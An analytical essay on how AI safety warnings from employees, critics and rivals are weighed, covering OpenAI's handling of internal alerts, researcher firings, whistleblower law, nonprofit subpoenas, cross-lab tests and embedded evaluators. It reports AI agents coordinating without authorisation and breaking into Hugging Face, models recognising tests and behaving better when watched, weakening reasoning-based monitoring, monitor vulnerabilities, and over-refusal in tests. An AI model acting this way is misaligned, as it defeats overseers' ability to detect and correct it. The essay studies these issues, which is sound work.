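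The changes in the August report are more useful. OpenAI is drawing up a list of model behaviors, graded by severity, that staff must escalate whether a machine or an employee detects them. The list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, so a team that saw what the May team saw would have to report it. OpenAI also plans to name the teams that must take part in a response and decide who may pause or end a test. It also plans a system that would end a test automatically if the people on call don't answer an alert quickly.

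That last measure wouldn't have changed the decision on June 27, when people did answer. The escalation rule probably would have, because it takes the first judgment about seriousness away from whoever is on call. But OpenAI wrote the rule with this incident in mind, and the next sign of trouble may not be on the list. Requiring staff to also report anything they can't explain would cover more, but would also cause more false alarms.

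OpenAI acted on some later warnings. On September 28 it announced that it wouldn't release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, 凤凰网 reports. By then people at the company knew what had happened in July, which probably made the concerns easier to believe.

Not every old warning deserves credit after an accident. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in a conference room that executives used. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that several former employees weren't surprised, and that some staff had raised security concerns before late 2022. The account of those concerns comes from five unnamed people, and people who have just heard about such a discovery can easily remember having expected it. A message from 2022 that mentioned access to meeting rooms would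 make the account more convincing.

### A resignation and two dozen unnamed sources

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his complaint that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and is failing "to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurries between launches. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

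Nobody can test the claim about care as it stands, because another employee could look at the same launches and judge the care sufficient. The comparison with nuclear plants is more helpful, because OpenAI could ask of each safeguard what would happen if the person responsible for it made the wrong call. On June 27, the answer was that the test would continue. An outside reviewer could do the same for every test of a dangerous ability and publish how many of those tests depend on a single judgment.

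It would also help to ask Robinson which launches he meant and which checks the company shortened or skipped. He was well placed to know, and he no longer has a boss to fear. Leaving a job over a concern is some evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can still misjudge a risk.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Outsiders can easily check the first three claims if OpenAI lets testers in. The last claim is as vague as Robinson's complaint until the company says what evidence would show that a model had passed that point.

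Seven weeks later, Axios published a broader warning, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources said the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources were familiar with the internal debates, but readers can't tell who they are, what each has seen or how many colleagues disagree.

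*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), which summarizes the Axios article, reports that some experts are convinced people can keep control even of much more capable models, while others want to pause training. The views of the two dozen people are not fully independent, because they work at two companies, have probably read many of the same internal documents, and talk to each other. Those who are worried are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

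An AI company could find out how common the fear is by surveying all its researchers, much as Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives about undue pressure. It could ask them anonymously whether they think a model is safe to release, what they expect to go wrong, and which test result would change their minds. The answers to the last two questions would be more useful than the percentage who think the model is safe.

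One of the employees' fears, that models can recognize when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, is already specific enough to test. Researchers can compare a model's behavior in an obvious test with its behavior in the same situation without clues that it is a test, or in ordinary work inside the company.

Whether models can recognize safety tests affects how much the results are worth. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Safe models pass the company's test 99% of the time, and dangerous ones pass 10% of the time. A model that passes then has only a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models usually recognize the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.2%. Before a company cites good test results to answer worried employees, it has to show that the models didn't recognize the tests.

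The companies' answers to these fears have been fairly general. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company won't speed up training or release until it is confident enough that its models are safe and under human control, and has promised not to give in to commercial or political pressure. More concretely, both companies have restricted access to some models because of their hacking abilities. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argue that AI could bring medical breakthroughs and that China could overtake the United States if American companies hold back. Those may be good reasons to accept some danger, but they aren't evidence of how large it is.

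### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1. Its sources said OpenAI suspected the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

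OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't publish details.

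The researchers replied on October 8 with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe doing their jobs under rules the company was still working out.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident | He was the technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job | His messages to METR and the rules in force at the time |
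| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Her requests to the IT department and the access log |
| Balesni | Putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests (his own interpretation) | He worked with other companies with the knowledge of senior staff and took out sensitive details first | The documents he shared and his managers' replies |

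Korbak says that OpenAI explained his firing to him only in conversation, not in writing. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI didn't connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. All three fired employees deny leaking information for a September article about how hard it was to monitor the Astra model.

Like a vague warning, OpenAI's accusation can't be tested by anyone outside the company, because it doesn't specify which information was shared, who received it or which policy was violated. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for withholding these details, such as protecting employees' privacy, avoiding a lawsuit or keeping the information itself confidential. The researchers have more to gain from talking, because their reputations depend on it. Their account is more specific and easier to disprove,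 which counts somewhat in its favor, but it is still one side's account.

Both readings could be partly right. A company might find a real but minor breach and punish it harshly because the employee has become inconvenient. The best evidence would be a comparison with how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled equally sensitive information but had nothing to do with safety. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could make that comparison in private and publish only its conclusion.

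In an earlier, somewhat similar case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, mainly for a memo he had shared with outside researchers about six months before. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, which relies largely on Aschenbrenner's own account, he had first removed the confidential parts, and OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028. The two disputes suggest that OpenAI's rules on sharing documents with outside experts weren't clear to the people who most needed them, though they don't prove a habit of retaliation.

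Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they can deter warnings. An employee who reads that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, and can't find out what they did wrong, will sensibly avoid such contact. Wang said the message to those who remained was that they "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI could easily write down what employees may share with an outside evaluator, which is one of the letter's requests. Later in October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

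The letter also contains a technical warning that is easy to overlook because of the quarrel. The researchers write that advanced models are getting harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning, and that companies shouldn't build models that make such monitoring even harder. The researchers are now aggrieved former employees, but this claim doesn't depend on their word. They quote Jakub, a senior figure still at OpenAI, as saying publicly that this kind of monitoring is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI can also test this claim by checking how often a monitor that reads the reasoning catches known misbehavior in each new model.

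### Where employees can take a warning

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, while many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. thevergetoday quotes them as saying that "some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed.

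California adopted part of this in a 2025 law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the sender every month and inform their directors every quarter. The US nuclear regulator can go much longer between letters to people who raise concerns.

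The law would have given limited protection to the people who gave warnings in 2026. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so it may not protect an engineer on another team who notices something odd. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The two employees who wrote about poor monitoring might have struggled to show reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale, and Robinson's complaint about the level of care probably isn't specific enough. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not disclosures to a nonprofit such as METR or to a newspaper.

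An employee could avoid the question of catastrophe by reporting that the company had broken the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the employee could report that the company never carried out a check it had promised. That claim is much easier to investigate than a prediction of disaster, but the employee can make it only if the framework promises something definite.

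The AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, and the office can reply through the same system. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches, though it might not do much to help someone who works for OpenAI in San Francisco.

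The companies' own policies are harder to compare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after press reports about agreements that kept former employees from criticizing it. The institute is a critic of the industry, but anyone could check whether a policy was public. The events of 2026 happened at OpenAI, so publishing a policy evidently isn't enough to get a warning to the right person.

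Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, because Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. But the warning signs in May and June involved no harm to anyone outside OpenAI, and the public learned about them only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

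No AI company seems to publish how many safety concerns its employees raise, how long they wait for an answer or how many concerns prove to be true. The US nuclear regulator has tracked similar figures for years. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports that reach the state, starting in January 2027. The summary won't cover warnings that stay inside the companies, which would include the emails to OpenAI's executives and everything its staff noticed in May and June.

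## Outside critics and rivals of AI companies

People outside an AI company usually know less about it than its employees do, and the company can more easily suspect them of working for a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI suspected several nonprofits of this and used a lawsuit to demand their records.

### The 2025 subpoenas

PBS (2026) reports that Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By 2025 he was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable purpose, and OpenAI was planning to restructure as a for-profit company.

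Many nonprofits also opposed the restructuring. One was Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, which filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and worked on California's AI safety law, SB 53. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes how a sheriff's deputy served Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena for documents as Calvin was sitting down to dinner in August. At least seven nonprofits have revealed that they received subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

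Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial competitor. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the advocacy groups' backers might hold stakes in competitors "worth billions of dollars", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The suspicion had some basis, since Musk had sued OpenAI repeatedly and had tried to buy it that February. But the evidence against the groups was thin. One clue was that the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the company had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

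Kwon also thought it suspicious that a safety group would side with Musk. But as the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out, most people in AI safety were skeptical of the restructuring. If 95% of groups that Musk secretly funded would oppose it, and 80% of other safety groups would too, opposition has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. That would raise a 5% chance of secret funding to about 6%.

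thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reprints the nine requests to Encode that Kwon published. Five concerned links to Musk or other named parties, and one concerned bids for OpenAI. In the other three, which were much broader, OpenAI asked for the identities of all of Encode's funders and for all its documents about OpenAI's governance and about SB 53. Kwon replied that "all documents" is standard language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down.

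Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to anyone there. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also received a subpoena. Tyler Johnston, who runs it, said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, accepts that OpenAI had a right to make narrow requests for evidence that Musk was harassing it. But he notes that Encode's brief already included information about Encode's funding. Three of the other groups hadn't filed a brief in Musk's case. They had all campaigned publicly against OpenAI's restructuring. Page had also campaigned against it, but anyone can check his account of the briefs against the court filings.

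Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly. Goldman reports that he wrote "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him using public information and shouldn't become "a frightening power". His objection is more persuasive than Calvin's because he shared the company's view of Musk and had something to lose by speaking.

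The trial in spring 2026 dealt with Musk's funding of OpenAI, and doesn't seem to have produced evidence that he paid Encode or the Midas Project. He did have a known link to another subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, which he gave $10 million in 2015. OpenAI had also filed a complaint with California's campaign finance regulator accusing CANI of hiding ties to Musk, as KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* describes. The complaint was an allegation, and it wasn't evidence about the other groups.

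The jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

### Claims that don't depend on the funder

If Musk had funded all of these groups, some of their claims would have been less believable, but others would have been just as easy to check.

| What critics claimed | What could settle it | Does it matter who paid them? |
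|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tried to weaken SB 53 | Its letter to the governor, which a former AI policy researcher posted online | No |
| The new structure makes it hard to hold OpenAI to its mission | Company law and OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general | No |
| OpenAI's leaders said one thing in public and planned another | The complete emails and diaries | Yes, if the critic picked the extracts |
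| Many independent groups oppose the restructuring | The groups' funding and contacts | Yes |

In the letter, OpenAI urged California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Kwon called this harmonizing standards, while Calvin called it gutting the bill. Readers can judge these descriptions by comparing the letter with the bill, regardless of who pays Calvin.

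OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast argued that only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting its public mission, and that they are unlikely to complain when it favors their interests instead. A lawyer can check the claim about who can sue by reading the law.

Musk's lawsuit also produced evidence that he couldn't have got just by asking. Hundreds of pages of internal messages became public, according to The Next Web, and other critics have since used evidence from the case in their own complaints about OpenAI's governance. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI (2026) accused Musk of quoting fragments of a private journal by its president, Greg Brockman, out of context. It also printed a longer extract of Musk's own 2017 remarks, in which he discussed turning OpenAI into a company. When a rival supplies evidence, each side should be free to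 add what the other left out, as happened here.

Using subpoenas to learn about funding burdened small critics and the people who talked to them. A group with three employees has to hire lawyers to answer a subpoena, and former OpenAI employees who had spoken privately to Encode could reasonably worry about who would read their messages. If small critics now stay quiet, OpenAI can't take their silence as evidence that it has improved.

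### Flaws that strangers found at OpenAI

Some outside warnings are much easier to test than others. Independent security researchers told The New York Times in September 2026 that they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have let them see the company's internal code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers said OpenAI disregarded their reports at first, much as its executives had dismissed two employees' emails about monitoring.

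OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company acts immediately when independent researchers report vulnerabilities. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, includes this reply. The two accounts conflict, but we could tell which is right by checking when the researcher reported each flaw, when OpenAI first replied and when it fixed the flaw.

A company can make an honest mistake in first dismissing a valid report, because companies get many reports of flaws that don't exist, as the curl project did in 2025. But a researcher who can read internal messages can prove it by describing one that only employees should have seen, and OpenAI could confirm the description in minutes.

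The same article quotes Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, who said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its competitors. He may be right, but his company could benefit if AI laboratories worry more about security. His remark is also too general to test, so the bug reports deserve much more attention.

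### Warnings that might be good for business

AI companies also warn about their own technology. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means frightening the government into passing rules that a large company can easily follow but its smaller competitors can't.

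Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement a week later rejecting what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policies. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei argued that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). That argument can be checked against SB 53, which Anthropic backed and which does reserve its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

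The exemption protects startups, which answers much of the charge, but a medium-sized competitor could still find the rules far more burdensome than Anthropic does. If following the rules costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August 2026, it is 0.03%.

Even if Anthropic does benefit, the danger could still be real. Sacks's argument is a good reason not to accept Anthropic's choice of regulations on trust, but finding out whether a model can hack a bank requires testing it.

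Some officials seem to have begun taking warnings about AI more seriously. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model later led the administration to reconsider its view of the dangers. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic had the same commercial interests before and after the model appeared, so its motives can't explain the change.

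Critics can also use the companies' own warnings against them. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a California court to freeze development of the most advanced models. The case has barely begun. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes executives' warnings of catastrophic harm.

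Sacks treats executives' warnings as sales tactics, while the nonprofits treat them as admissions. Both readings require guessing why an executive spoke. A warning that leads to lawsuits is an expensive sales tactic, so it is somewhat more likely to be sincere, but the executive may not have foreseen the lawsuits. Test results would be better evidence for either side.

### What rivals said about xAI

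In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". About a day later, the company released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, a developer's report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and acknowledged that he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that other laboratories' practices had problems too, but that those laboratories at least tested their models before release and published the results.

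The rivals were right that xAI hadn't published a system card for Grok 4, which anyone could see, but they weren't in a position to know whether the company had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that it had tested for dangerous abilities, but the company hadn't released the results. In August, it published a model card with some results.

Researchers at competing companies will also find it easier to criticize a practice that their own employers avoid than one that they share. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, arguing that the model wasn't at the frontier.

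Investors' criticism of rival companies is also hard to weigh because they have a financial interest. In October 2025, Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, praised Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticized unnamed laboratories for bots that "sometimes go full-fascist". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that xAI wasn't among the companies he praised. Hoffman's praise for Anthropic is weak evidence, but the posts by xAI's chatbot, Grok, were public, so others could check them without relying on him.

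European regulators later opened investigations into Grok over antisemitic content and sexualized deepfakes, according to Fortune (2026). The regulators don't sell a competing chatbot, so their decision to investigate is some evidence that the rivals' complaints weren't just marketing. But opening an investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, and these investigations concern what Grok produced rather than how xAI tested it.

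### Testing each other's models

A rival's criticism is more useful when the rival can run tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions, and o3 was the main exception.

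OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In some tests, though, they did worse than its o3 model at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

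Both companies published results that favored the other, and these are the most believable because neither company had a commercial reason to invent them. The results unfavorable to the other company are more useful than an ordinary complaint from a competitor, since the criticized company could repeat the test on its own model.

The exercise had several limits. Each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better, so the results don't support a fair ranking. Some results were also less relevant by the time they came out because OpenAI had already released GPT-5. The arrangement was also voluntary. That summer Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

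Testing a public model reveals little about what happens inside the company that built it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that no competitor could have observed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Banks, meat plants and nuclear power stations have long had inspectors on site. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as an employee doing the same work, including access to internal systems, documents and staff.

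Two early attempts took place in 2026.

| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One person from METR | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site |
| Task | Try to get past part of the system that monitors internal agents | Investigate how agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident |
| Result | Several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about | An outside account of the agents' behavior |
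| Main limit | Covered only some of the monitoring | No chance to question the model involved, and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |

The visit to Anthropic is the more encouraging of the two, because the evaluator found weaknesses before they led to a known accident. At OpenAI, the evaluators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

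Short visits by evaluators can miss a problem. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first known sign of trouble, around May 26, and the start of the break-in on July 11. If an evaluator spent three weeks a year at the company, starting on a random day, the visit would have only about an 18% chance of overlapping with that period. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

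They also want evaluators and companies to agree in advance who hears about a serious problem. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to respond to the evaluators' findings. Any concern left unresolved would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the arrangement matures, the most serious unresolved concerns should also go to a government body.

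An agreed way for evaluators to report concerns might have helped at OpenAI in May, when one team saw agents using a message board but the incident responders didn't hear about it. An evaluator who noticed the board could have told someone outside that team. But the evaluator would still have had to recognize that the board mattered, and OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop the test.

Under the proposal, the company could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers if a removal affected their conclusions. Without this protection, a clean report might only mean that the company had edited it. Companies would also have to give reasons for refusing access. Rules for employees matter too, since Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

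Amodei has said Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. Outsiders can easily check these promises if the companies publish who the evaluators are, when they started and what they couldn't see.

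It also matters who chooses and pays outside evaluators. In Gujarat, pollution auditors became far more accurate when factories stopped choosing and paying them. An AI company has similar influence over an evaluator whose contract it can decline to renew, even if it never threatens to do so. An industry fund that assigned evaluators at random would reduce that influence, although few organizations can do these evaluations yet.

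### Protecting people who report flaws

Most outside critics will never get inside access to OpenAI. They can test public products, but a company may suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms. To prove that internal messages are exposed, a researcher may have to read one, which could be illegal.

In 2024 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for researchers who test AI models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to take legal action against them and not to close their accounts, or at least to offer an independent appeal if they did close an account. Many software companies already give security researchers legal protection, often as part of a bug bounty. But the bug bounty OpenAI opened in 2023 excluded problems with the content of its models' responses, so a researcher who found a way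 to make ChatGPT give dangerous advice had to report it elsewhere.

A safe harbor doesn't oblige the company to listen, so security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the company has repaired it. The deadline gives a stranger some influence over a company that would rather ignore the report, and gives an honest company time to fix the problem first.

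Disclosure deadlines work less well for flaws in a model's behavior. Engineers can often correct a programming error in days, but a jailbreak may keep working in some form through several new versions, and publishing it would help people misuse the model. The same jailbreak also often works on several companies' models. A researcher who finds one should be able to report it to all of them at once, so that the others can act on the report even if one dismisses it.
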